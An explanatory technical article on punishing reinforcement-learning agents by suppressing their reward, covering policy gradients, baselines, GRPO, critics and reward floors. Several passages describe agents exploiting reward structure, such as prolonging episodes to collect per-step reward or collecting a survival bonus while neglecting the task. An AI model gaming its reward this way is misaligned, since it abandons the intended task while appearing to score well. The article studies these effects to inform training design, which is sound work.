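# Suppressing reward as a penalty in reinforcement learning: credit assignment, policy drift and learned helplessness

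## What reward suppression is and how policy-gradient learners use reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. In reward suppression, the designer punishes the agent for breaking a rule by holding its reward at or near zero for a set period, whatever the agent does in that time. This period, called the suppression window, may be measured in steps, rounds or training updates. During the window, the reward can be zero or a small constant called a reward floor, such as 0.1 where the usual reward is about 1.

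The nearest human equivalent to reward suppression would be suspension without pay, whose effects most people could guess. The effect on a learning algorithm is harder to guess because it depends entirely on how the algorithm's update rule turns a run of zeros, or of 0.1s, into changes in behaviour.

### From reward to behaviour

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the methods discussed here, the policy is a set of probabilities. Suppose an agent takes action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1. Normally, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.

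The agent computes its action probabilities from one adjustable number per action. In this toy case it stores those numbers directly, whereas a neural network produces them from millions of parameters. The softmax function turns the numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The numbers 2.2 for A and 0 for B give almost exactly 0.9 and 0.1.

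Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, three rewards of 1 give a return of 2.71. If a suppression window removes the last two, the return falls to 1. In the two-action example, each episode lasts a single step, so the return equals the reward.

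A policy gradient is a learning method that raises the probability of actions in proportion to how well they scored. The oldest of the standard algorithms is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. In the modern notation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses for it, each action the agent takes contributes this update:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and α for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in situation s. The baseline b is a reference value, and the return minus the baseline is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the advantage is zero, that action doesn't change the parameters.

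In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the rule without a baseline for a softmax policy with one number per action. The chosen action's number changes by α(1 − π)R, where α is the learning rate, π is that action's probability and R is the reward. Every other action's number changes by −απR, where π is now that other action's probability. With a learning rate of 0.5, if the agent draws A and receives 1, A's number rises by 0.05 and B's falls by 0.05, which raises the probability of A from 0.900 to about 0.909. If it draws B and receives 0, neither number changes. Mei and colleagues proved that this rule ends up choosing the best action, even with a constant learning rate. Their proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. A flat reward, which gives the same return whatever the agent does, breaks that assumption for every pair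 of actions.

With a baseline of 0.9, the agent's average reward, drawing A gives an advantage of 0.1 and moves each number by only 0.005. Drawing B gives an advantage of −0.9 and moves each number by 0.405, again in favour of A. Averaged over many draws, A's number rises by 0.045 per step with or without the baseline. In general, a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

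A baseline usually reduces noise, but in this lopsided example it adds noise because the rare draw of B now produces a large correction. The benefit is easier to see when all returns are large and similar. If A returned 101 and B returned 100, an agent without a baseline would strongly reinforce whichever action it happened to draw, and would take a long time to learn the real difference of 1.

The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. In larger tasks the expected return varies between situations, so designers train a second model, the critic, to predict it. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) describes an algorithm that runs an episode, computes the return for each step, and subtracts the critic's prediction. It then uses the difference to update both the critic and the policy. A penalty that lowers the return therefore changes the critic as well as the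 policy, unless the designer excludes the penalty from the critic's training.

### Actor-critic methods, PPO and GRPO

Most current systems use descendants of REINFORCE that differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and in how far one update may go.

- An actor-critic method trains the policy (the actor) and the critic side by side, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the critic as the evaluator of the policy that the actor is learning.
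- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) typically keeps a critic and adds a brake: once an action's probability has moved a set fraction in the direction its advantage calls for, the same batch of experience pushes it no further.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes as a critic-free way to cut training cost, makes several attempts at the same task and takes the baseline from the scores of that group.

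The training objective often includes two further terms. An entropy bonus favours policies that spread out their probabilities, so on its own it would move the example agent from 0.9 and 0.1 towards an even split. A KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy of itself. Lambert notes that many recent systems that train language models to reason leave out the KL penalty. Both terms can change the policy even when the task gives no reward.

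### Four things that "suppression" can mean

People use similar words for several different interventions. For a policy-gradient learner, these interventions differ in how much reward contrast they leave, meaning how much the return still differs between the actions the agent tries. The table shows each one applied to the two-action agent.

| Intervention | Reward for A | Reward for B | Difference |
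|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal reward) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward floor of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Time-out | the choice has no effect | the choice has no effect | none while it lasts |

The floor and the multiplied reward are especially easy to confuse because both give 0.1 for A. This agent chooses A nine times in ten, so a log of its rewards would look much the same in either case. But the floor also gives 0.1 for B, while multiplication keeps A's reward above B's by a tenth of the original difference.

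Robotics researchers have used multiplied rewards extensively. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to climb stairs and obstacles while respecting limits such as those on joint torque and contact force. At each step they multiplied the reward by 1 − δ, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the size of the violation. They also passed δ to the learning algorithm as the probability that the episode had ended, which reduces the value of everything that comes later. The maximum δ is 1 for limits the robot must never break, while for softer limits it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A small violation therefore reduces the reward less than a large one, and the robot can learn which way leads back inside the limits. The factor also depends on the violation at that moment, whereas a suppression window runs its full length even after the agent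 has stopped the penalized behavior.

Multiplying the reward by a factor below 1 shrinks its negative terms along with its positive ones. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, where they applied the same method to a simulated walking robot with an arm. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 0.4 for wasted power. A factor of 0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.2, and a factor of 0 removes it, so the robot is penalized less for wasting power just when it breaks a limit. Their remedy is to rewrite every such penalty as a bounded bonus for the desired behavior, which the factor can shrink without raising the reward.

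A time-out changes the environment and leaves the reward function alone. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game in which agents collect apples and can tag one another with a beam. A tagged agent leaves the game for 25 steps, and its only penalty is losing the chance to collect. The agents in that study learned by estimating the value of each action, not by policy gradient, but the same penalty can be applied to policy-gradient learners. An agent in time-out takes no actions that matter, so an update has little to strengthen or weaken. An agent under reward suppression, by contrast, keeps acting in a world that still responds to it, and all of those actions enter the training data with the same flat reward.

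Termination is the extreme case. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode early whenever the agent violates a constraint. The paper's argument is that an ideal policy would never violate one, so it doesn't need to learn what to do afterwards. In this literature, "termination" can mean either that the episode really ends or that the simulation continues while the learning algorithm treats later reward as lost. Chane-Sane and colleagues use termination in the second sense. So does *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the weight on future reward falls exponentially with the size of the violation and the episode ends only when the environment signals an end.

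How abruptly the reward disappears can decide whether the agent learns at all. Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their graded version with an all-or-nothing version, in which any violation ended all future reward. In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four training runs, the graded version earned a total reward of about 683 and exceeded the torque limits 0.5% of the time. The all-or-nothing version earned zero. The robot had to satisfy more than 60 constraint terms, and the all-or-nothing version might well do better on a task with only one or two. But Chane-Sane and colleagues offer a general explanation for the failure, which is that every action inside the forbidden region led to the same result, so the agent had nothing to learn from.

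### Withholding reward and giving negative reward

Suppression removes reward the agent would have earned, whereas a fine gives it a negative reward. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses an apple-collecting game much like the one above, but there the beam gives its target a reward of −50 and its user −1, while an apple is worth 1.

Withholding reward can't take away more than the agent would have earned. The two-action agent earns 0.9 per step on average, so it loses 13.5 if its reward is held at zero for 15 steps, or 12 if its reward is held at a floor of 0.1. A fine subtracted from the reward can be as large as the designer chooses and can be applied to the offending action itself.

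Withholding reward works as a penalty only where the normal reward is positive. If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal, setting its reward to zero raises its return. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards.

The baseline determines whether the update rule treats the two penalties differently. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026), a study of agents that bid in auctions, points out that in REINFORCE without a baseline, an action followed by a zero return adds nothing to the update. A negative return lowers the action's probability. With a positive baseline, a zero return lowers it too. For the example agent, whose baseline is 0.9, a reward of 0 gives an advantage of −0.9, a floor of 0.1 gives −0.8 and a fine of 1 gives −1.9. At the start of the window, withheld reward therefore affects a learner with a baseline as a smaller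 fine would, and the floor has a slightly weaker effect.

### The case for a small floor

The explicit proposal for suppression with a floor comes from Liu Hung Ming (March 2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, who holds an agent's reward at 0.1 for 15 rounds after a violation and then allows a grace period of 20 rounds. Liu gives three reasons for paying 0.1 instead of nothing:

1. The floor keeps a weak gradient alive, where a run of zero rewards would make the gradient vanish.
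2. It prevents policy drift and learned helplessness. Policy drift is a change in behaviour during the window that no reward difference called for, and learned helplessness, a term from animal research, is a failure to act or explore after experience of outcomes the learner could not control. Liu argues that complete removal of reward sets the policy drifting at random and erases what the agent had learned about its task.
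3. It keeps the advantage small but strictly negative, so that the agent's updates steer it away from the penalised behaviour.

These arguments about mechanism have little experimental support. Liu chose the 15 rounds after preliminary sweeps, but appears to report no run that varied the floor, for example by comparing 0.1 with 0. The paper lists testing each part of the method separately as future work.

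The update rule gives some grounds for doubt, because a policy gradient needs reward differences between actions and a constant 0.1 provides no more of them than a constant 0. The third reason depends on the baseline, since 0.1 is a bad result only if the baseline is higher. Liu trains the critic to predict the original reward, without the penalties, which would keep the baseline high. But with a baseline of 0.9, the advantage is also negative at a reward of zero, and the 0.1 floor only brings it slightly closer to zero.

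## Why a flat reward gives no direction to learn in

Each action has its own gradient, pointing in its own direction. A constant reward weights these gradients equally, so they cancel on average. A reward floor therefore doesn't preserve a weak average gradient, contrary to Liu's first reason for using one. The update rule seems to support Liu because it multiplies the gradient by the return, but this only means that a return of one tenth shrinks individual updates without eliminating them.

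### The cancellation, step by step

Suppose that in some situation s every action brings the same return c. The REINFORCE update for an action a is then proportional to c ∇ log π(a | s). To find the average update, weight each action's term by the probability that the agent takes it:

E[c ∇ log π(a | s)] = c Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all the actions, and three steps reduce it to zero.

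1. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The π in front cancels the π underneath, which leaves c Σ ∇π(a | s).
2. A sum of gradients equals the gradient of the sum, so this is c ∇ Σ π(a | s).
3. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The expression is therefore c ∇1, and the gradient of a constant is 0.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up course, gives the same proof and calls the result the expected grad-log-prob lemma. The lemma is also why subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. A floor is a baseline with the sign reversed, so giving every action a reward of 0.1 has exactly the same effect as giving no reward and subtracting a baseline of −0.1.

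When the two-action agent draws A, the gradient is +0.1 for A's number and −0.1 for B's. When it draws B, the gradient is −0.9 for A's number and +0.9 for B's. The push towards B is nine times as strong, but the agent draws A nine times as often, so the average gradient for A's number is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The constant c multiplies both terms, so the expected gradient is 0 whether the floor is 0, 0.1 or 100.

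In longer episodes the argument applies at each step separately. With 15 steps of the window left, a floor of 0.1 adds up to an undiscounted return of 1.5, and with one step left it adds up to 0.1. This sum depends on the number of steps left, not on which action the agent takes. If the return also counts rewards from after the window, those may still depend on what the agent did inside it. They then supply some reward contrast, but would supply just as much if the reward inside the window were 0. The violation that opened the window is different, because the agent could have kept its normal reward by acting otherwise.

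### Average updates and single updates

An agent draws one action, or a batch of them, and updates on what it drew, never computing the average over all its possible actions. The next table shows how much the logit difference (A's number minus B's), which determines the probabilities, changes after a single draw with a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline.

| Reward during the window | Change if the agent draws A | Change if it draws B | Average change |
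|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (A 1, B 0) | +0.020 | 0 | +0.018 |
| Zero for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.1 for both | +0.002 | −0.018 | 0 |
| Normal reward times 0.1 | +0.002 | 0 | +0.0018 |

A reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged here, whereas the floor moves it at every step towards whichever action the agent drew. These movements average out to zero. OpenAI makes the general point that such terms have zero mean but nonzero variance, so they add noise to the estimated gradient and the learner needs more samples to find the real signal.

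The noise is small in this example. One step has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so 15 steps would typically shift the logit difference by about 0.023 and A's probability by about 0.2 percentage points. The policy can move further in larger networks and over longer windows. The comparison still counts against Liu's argument that the floor prevents drift, because for a learner without a baseline, the floor is the only one of the two that causes random movement.

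With a baseline, both zero reward and the floor produce noisy updates. If the baseline is still 0.9 and the reward is zero, drawing A changes the logit difference by −0.018 and drawing B changes it by +0.162. These changes again average to zero over the policy's draws. With the floor, the changes are −0.016 and +0.144, so the noise is about a ninth smaller.

The same arithmetic undermines Liu's third reason, that a negative advantage steers the agent away from the penalised behaviour. When every action receives the same negative advantage, the agent moves away from each in turn and, on average, ends up where it started. A penalty can steer the agent only if it applies to some actions and not others.

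### When the reward is almost flat

Few rewards outside a suppression window are perfectly constant, so it matters how quickly learning fades as the differences shrink. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, gave an early answer for language models, which treat a prompt as the situation and a whole response as the action. For rewards between −1 and 1, they proved that

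‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · J · σ(x)^(2/3)

V(x) is the model's expected reward on input x, and the left-hand side is the length of its gradient. L is the length of the output in tokens (the word fragments the model produces one at a time). J is a limit on how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to changes in its parameters. σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the outputs the model would produce for that input.

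The average reward does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound. In the two-action example, the standard deviation σ is 0.3 under the normal reward, 0.03 under the multiplied reward and 0 under any floor. When σ is 0, the bound forces the gradient to 0. Between those points, it gives only a loose upper limit. Multiplying the reward by 0.1 cuts σ tenfold, which lowers the bound to about 22% of its former value, but the true gradient falls to exactly 10%. Razin and colleagues proved a similar bound for PPO, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each batch and depends on how far the policy has moved since it collected that batch.

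They then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which were already small models in 2023. Three of the datasets contained many inputs for which the model's outputs earned low rewards that barely varied. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the model often continued the text instead of answering questions about it, so nearly all its outputs earned about the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward least on such inputs. The correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the later change in that reward was 0.48, compared with 0.05 when they trained the same model on correct answers instead.

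Razin and colleagues tested whether this was due to poor exploration, with the model never sampling a good answer. They used classification tasks with only a few possible labels, where they could compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, and then rewarded a single label, which for some examples was outside that set. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised training reached one quickly. In another version, they made the initial reward on those examples relatively high, and reinforcement learning still could not improve it. Of all their experiments, this one bears most directly on the floor, because it shows that raising the level of the reward did not help when the differences stayed small.

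The usual adjustments did not help either. On NarrativeQA, the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates, a higher sampling temperature and a stronger entropy bonus all did worse, and the best of these nine settings reached only 0.080. Supervised training before the reinforcement learning raised the result to 0.537. With just 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps in this supervised phase, the model still reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase.

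That remedy works because better answers exist and already receive a higher reward. The supervised phase makes the model likely to produce some of them, so its samples then differ in reward. During a suppression window, no answer receives a higher reward than any other. Supervised examples could still change the agent's behaviour, but the reward would give it nothing more to learn from.

### Groups of attempts with equal scores

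Language-model training with GRPO produces flat rewards every day, without anybody intending a punishment. For attempt i in a group, GRPO computes the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where both statistics come from the rewards of that group. If all eight attempts in a group receive 0.1, the mean is 0.1 and every numerator is 0. The denominator is 0 too. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, the formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero. Others add a small constant to the denominator, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through that version for a group in which every attempt fails. The answer is again zero.

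When the reward is flat, each attempt's reward contributes exactly zero to the update in GRPO, whereas in REINFORCE the contributions cancel only on average over many samples. The reward therefore doesn't even add noise in GRPO, and only other terms in the objective, such as a KL penalty, can still move the policy.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived how large the update is when the scores do differ. For right-or-wrong rewards with k correct attempts out of G, the update on one task equals

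√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of the correct attempts − average direction of the wrong ones)

"Direction" here means the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. With eight attempts, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the group's advantages always sum to zero. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) similarly finds that the gradient is at most proportional to this standard deviation in versions of GRPO without the KL penalty. For right-or-wrong scores, this is a tighter bound than the 2023 one, which uses the standard deviation raised to the two-thirds power.

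If a model solves a task with probability p, all G attempts at it get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1% for p = 0.5 and 43% for p = 0.9, as when the two-action agent chooses A. In recent measurements across whole training sets, about half of the groups of attempts had equal scores.

- Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, ran a model with 1.7 billion parameters eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so 51.4% gave no contrast. In training, the share of zero-variance groups (those with equal scores) was 62% with four attempts per problem, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.
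- Bay and Yearick calculated a share of 44% for groups of eight, from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems.
- Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, found equal scores in 58.8% of the 16,882 steps of one training run. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) finds the same tendency in agents that operate phone screens, and attributes the rise during training to policies becoming consistently right on some tasks and consistently wrong on others.

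The strongest evidence about the floor comes from problems that a model always solves. Every attempt at them earns the full reward of 1, ten times Liu's floor, but the reward-driven update is still zero. The model always solved about a third of the flat problems in Koyluoglu's set.

It is less clear how much harm zero-variance groups do. Zhang, Han and colleagues (*Train Less, Learn More*, 2026) compared two variants of GRPO at successive checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and relative test performance. But a better model fails completely on fewer problems, so better performance could explain the lower share just as well as the reverse. Koyluoglu deliberately reduced the number of zero-variance groups by choosing problems likely to give mixed results. The reduction ranged from 55% to 96% across ten training configurations. Accuracy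 usually rose, but the size of the gain was unrelated to the size of the reduction. With only ten configurations, that result is very uncertain (the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.63 to +0.63).

The main harm from a flat reward is probably wasted computation. With problems drawn at random, about half of Koyluoglu's groups gave the model nothing to learn from, yet it still improved, from 37.5% to 41.6% in the best configuration. This is mild evidence against the idea that unrewarded attempts by themselves erase what a model has learned. It isn't conclusive, because the other half of the groups had differing rewards throughout training, while a suppression window may cover everything the agent does.

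### What happens when every reward shrinks

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a consequence for designers who suppress reward by multiplying it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, trained language models to imitate online shoppers and had to decide whether a badly formatted response should earn zero or a negative reward. They proved that under GRPO the choice makes no difference as long as one set of rewards is a shifted and positively scaled copy of the other. If each reward r becomes αr + β, with α above 0, then

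- the mean becomes α × mean + β, so the shift β drops out of every numerator;
- the standard deviation becomes α × standard deviation, so the scale α drops out of the fraction.

Their example is a group with one success and three failures. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Rewards of 1, −1, −1, −1 give the same advantages.

When rewards are normalized within each group, rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 train the agent in almost the same way as rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. Multiplying every reward in a group by 0.1 as a penalty therefore lowers the average reward but has almost no effect on the policy, so it neither punishes the agent nor harms its learning.

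Scale invariance also causes a problem when the designer applies the floor to individual attempts. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail, and one also breaks a rule. If the designer gives the rule-breaking attempt the floor of 0.1 and the other three 0, the rewards are again 0.1, 0, 0, 0. The violation receives an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would, and training makes it more likely. A floor of 0.001 would have almost the same effect. Giving the violation 0 would at least keep the four rewards equal.

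If the denominator includes a small constant, the invariance to scaling breaks down as the spread of the rewards approaches the size of that constant, and the advantages shrink towards zero. With a constant of 0.0001, multiplying the rewards above by 0.1 lowers the advantages by about 0.2%, and multiplying them by 0.001 lowers them by about 19%. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, is still invariant to shifts but not to scaling. The next table compares the methods on tasks with one reward per attempt.

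| Change to every reward | REINFORCE, average update | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiply by 0.1 | one tenth | almost unchanged | one tenth |
| Replace with 0.1 | zero | zero | zero |
| Replace with 0 | zero | zero | zero |

Where the table shows one tenth, the agent may not learn ten times more slowly. Many systems use the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients and would eventually undo much of a uniform reduction. If there is also a KL penalty, though, the smaller reward has less weight relative to that penalty.

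### When a constant reward is not flat

All of this assumes that the agent can't change how many times it receives the floor reward. If its actions affect the length of the episode, a reward of 0.1 per step adds up to more in a long episode than in a short one, so the return depends on what the agent does.

*RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to textbook exercises, adds a constant C to every reward in an episode of T steps and finds that the undiscounted return grows by T × C. An agent in a maze would then do better to stay in it. With a floor of 0.1 per step, an episode that ends after 5 steps returns 0.5 and one that lasts 15 steps returns 1.5. This difference of 1 is as large as the normal difference between A and B in the running example. Discounting at 0.9 per step reduces the returns to 0.41 and 0.79, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. Zero reward returns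 0 in both cases, so here the floor differs from zero reward because it creates a gradient that favours delay.

Experiments with positive rewards show how strong this incentive can be. In adversarial imitation learning, the agent earns reward for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from an expert's, and some versions of the method pay a positive amount at every step. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents trained with positive rewards failed the task in every environment tested, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards biased agents towards ending episodes early. They worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end an episode, but where there were other ways, agents used them and succeeded less often. Unlike a floor, the positive rewards in these experiments varied with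 behaviour, so the agents prolonged their episodes even though they had something better to learn.

A fixed bonus can help an agent learn when the agent's behaviour determines whether it keeps the bonus, and such cases may be part of the floor's appeal. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a simulated walker that receives a fixed bonus for each step on which it has not fallen. With no bonus, the agent struggled to discover even a basic gait. A bonus of 1 gave the best results, measured without counting the bonus itself, and with a bonus of 5 the agent collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task. The bonus taught the walker something because falling ended it, so staying upright brought more reward than falling. A floor given regardless of behaviour creates no such difference.

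Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Shop-R1* that constant shifts can create such incentives in ordinary discounted returns, but they distinguish these returns from GRPO's comparison within a group. GRPO avoids the incentives only if the floor is added once per attempt. If a floor of 0.1 is added at every step, attempts of 5, 5, 5 and 15 steps score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the longest receives an advantage of 1.73. A smaller floor would favor the longest attempt just as strongly, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

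Liu's claim about vanishing gradients therefore fails wherever the floor is constant. Where episode length makes the claim hold, the agent learns to stall. Under a floor, each sampled gradient has a size above zero, so a designer watching that number in a training log could wrongly conclude that the agent is still learning. A better check is to freeze the policy and see whether the average gradient shrinks towards zero as more samples are added. If it does, the remedy is to give some actions more reward than others during the window, since no choice of floor will create that difference.

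## What happens to the critic and the network's capacity to learn

An agent with a critic gets large negative advantages at the start of a suppression window, because the critic still predicts the normal reward. If the critic learns from the suppressed reward, these advantages shrink during the window and turn positive after it. If the critic learns from the unsuppressed reward, they stay large and negative until the window ends. A floor of 0.1 changes the advantages by about a tenth in both cases.

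### Entering the window

Suppose that an agent normally earns between 0.9 and 1.1 per round, that its critic predicts the average of 1, and that each round is a separate one-step episode. After each round the critic moves a fifth of the way from its prediction V towards the reward r:

V ← V + 0.2 (r − V)

In the first round of the window, the reward is 0, so the advantage is −1. The critic's prediction then drops to 0.8, so the next two advantages are −0.8 and −0.64. With a floor of 0.1, the gap between prediction and reward starts at 0.9 and shrinks at the same rate, so every advantage is 0.9 times as large. A critic that trains on the unsuppressed reward keeps predicting 1, so its advantages don't shrink.

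| Advantage | Critic learns from suppressed reward, zero | Same critic, floor of 0.1 | Critic learns from unsuppressed reward, zero | Same critic, floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Round 2 | −0.80 | −0.72 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Round 5 | −0.41 | −0.37 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Round 10 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Round 15 | −0.044 | −0.040 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Total | −4.8 | −4.3 | −15 | −13.5 |

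After the 15th update, the advantage at zero reward would be about −0.035. Within each round, every possible action gets the same advantage, so the changes to the policy still cancel on average.

The advantages fade more slowly when the critic's step size is smaller. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the advantage after 15 rounds is still −0.86 and the total is −14. Long tasks also slow the fading. Suppose the agent stays in one situation, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic predicts the whole discounted return, which is 10. If the critic updates towards the reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next step, each update removes only 2% of that prediction, even with a step size of 0.2. The total over 15 steps is then about −13. Within a short window, a critic that learns slowly or predicts rewards far ahead may therefore behave much like one that is never trained on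 the suppressed reward.

The last column of the table corresponds to Liu's design, in which the floor is supposed to keep the advantage "small but strictly negative". An advantage of −0.9 isn't small for this agent, whose usual advantages lie between −0.1 and +0.1. A critic that learned from the suppressed reward would produce small negative advantages late in the window, but it would also do so if the reward were zero.

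On a hard task, the floor can make the advantage positive instead of negative. If the agent normally earns 0.05 on average, a floor of 0.1 gives every action an advantage of +0.05, so the agent receives more reward during the penalty than before it. Zero reward can't have this effect unless the critic predicts a negative return.

Liu worries about a vanishing gradient in the whole training loss, which also includes the critic's squared error and an entropy bonus. The floor doesn't strengthen the critic's part of the gradient either. If the critic did learn from the suppressed reward, its error would be larger with the reward at zero than with the floor.

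Common PPO settings, such as those used in *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024), normalise advantages within each minibatch, the small set of samples used for one gradient step. They usually do this in the same way as GRPO does within a group. If a minibatch lies wholly inside the window and every advantage is −1, all the advantages become zero. If half the samples come from inside the window with an advantage of −1 and half from outside with 0, the advantages become −1 and +1 respectively. Training then strongly reinforces the ordinary actions merely because they took place outside the window.

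### Leaving the window

When normal reward returns after 15 rounds at zero, the critic that learned from the suppressed reward predicts only 0.035. Before the suppression, an action that earned 1.1 had an advantage of +0.1 and one that earned 0.9 had an advantage of −0.1. Now their advantages are +1.06 and +0.86, so training strongly reinforces whichever action the agent takes first, whether it is better or worse than usual.

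The better action's advantage is still higher by 0.2, so the average update favours it as much as before. But the agent updates on the actions it draws, and for a while it strengthens nearly all of them. If rewards average 1 again, the critic's estimate takes 11 updates to rise back above 0.9, where the weaker action's advantage turns negative. After a window with a floor of 0.1, it takes 10.

This rebound could reinforce the violation itself. If an agent repeats the forbidden behaviour in the first round of Liu's grace period, when no new penalty can start, and earns 1.1, the behaviour gets an advantage ten times its usual size. Liu avoids this by training the critic on the original reward, so it still predicts 1 when the window closes.

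The rebound also offsets the negative advantages from inside the window. Each critic update equals 0.2 times the advantage, so the advantages over any stretch of rounds add up to the total change in the critic's prediction divided by 0.2. Once the prediction returns to 1, that total change is zero. In the example, the 15 rounds of suppression contribute −4.82 and the next 20 rounds contribute about +4.77. An agent that behaves the same way throughout therefore gets almost no net push in either direction.

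A critic trained on the unsuppressed reward produces no such rebound, so the total of −15 remains. Because this total applies to good and bad actions alike, it mainly affects the size of the policy's random movements.

### A critic with a window flag

Both the initial drop and the rebound occur because the critic receives the same inputs inside and outside the window, so it makes the same prediction for both. If windows take up 15 rounds in every 50, a slow critic settles at about 0.7. Actions outside a window then have an advantage of about +0.3, and those inside have one of about −0.7.

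A designer can give the critic an input flag that is 1 during a window and 0 otherwise. After a few windows, the critic can learn to predict 0 when the flag is on and 1 when it is off. The advantage is then zero from the first round of the window, and the usual advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 return as soon as the window closes. With a floor, the critic learns to predict 0.1 inside the window, and the advantage is again zero. If returns extend over several steps, the critic also needs the number of rounds left in the window.

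The critic can use the flag without the agent seeing it, because the critic is needed only during training. Researchers call this arrangement an asymmetric actor-critic, and roboticists often use it to give the critic information from a simulator that a real robot would lack. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) compares bounds on the learning error with and without the extra information. The bound for an ordinary critic includes terms for aliasing, which occurs when different situations look the same to the learner. Those terms disappear when the critic has the extra information.

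Their proof covers critics that are linear in a fixed set of features and have access to the full state of the environment, so it doesn't directly cover a neural network with a single flag. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), Ebi and colleagues have since extended the method to any additional information about the state, which would include a flag. The designer should add the flag to the critic's usual inputs rather than replace any of them, because earlier versions that gave the critic the state but not the agent's history produced biased gradients, as Lambrechts and colleagues recount.

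The flag removes the penalty from the actions inside the window, where the agent learned nothing useful from it anyway. Any remaining learning signal has to come from the action that opened the window, through the future reward the agent lost by taking it. If each round is a separate episode, as in the example, the return for that action doesn't include the lost reward, so a suppression window with a flagged critic would have almost no effect on the policy.

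### When the critic's errors favour some actions

So far the advantage has been the same for every action because it came from the received reward minus one prediction. Many actor-critic methods instead use the temporal-difference advantage:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. The critic's prediction for s′ stands in for the rewards still to come. This makes training less noisy, but errors in the critic can then favour one action over another even when the reward is flat.

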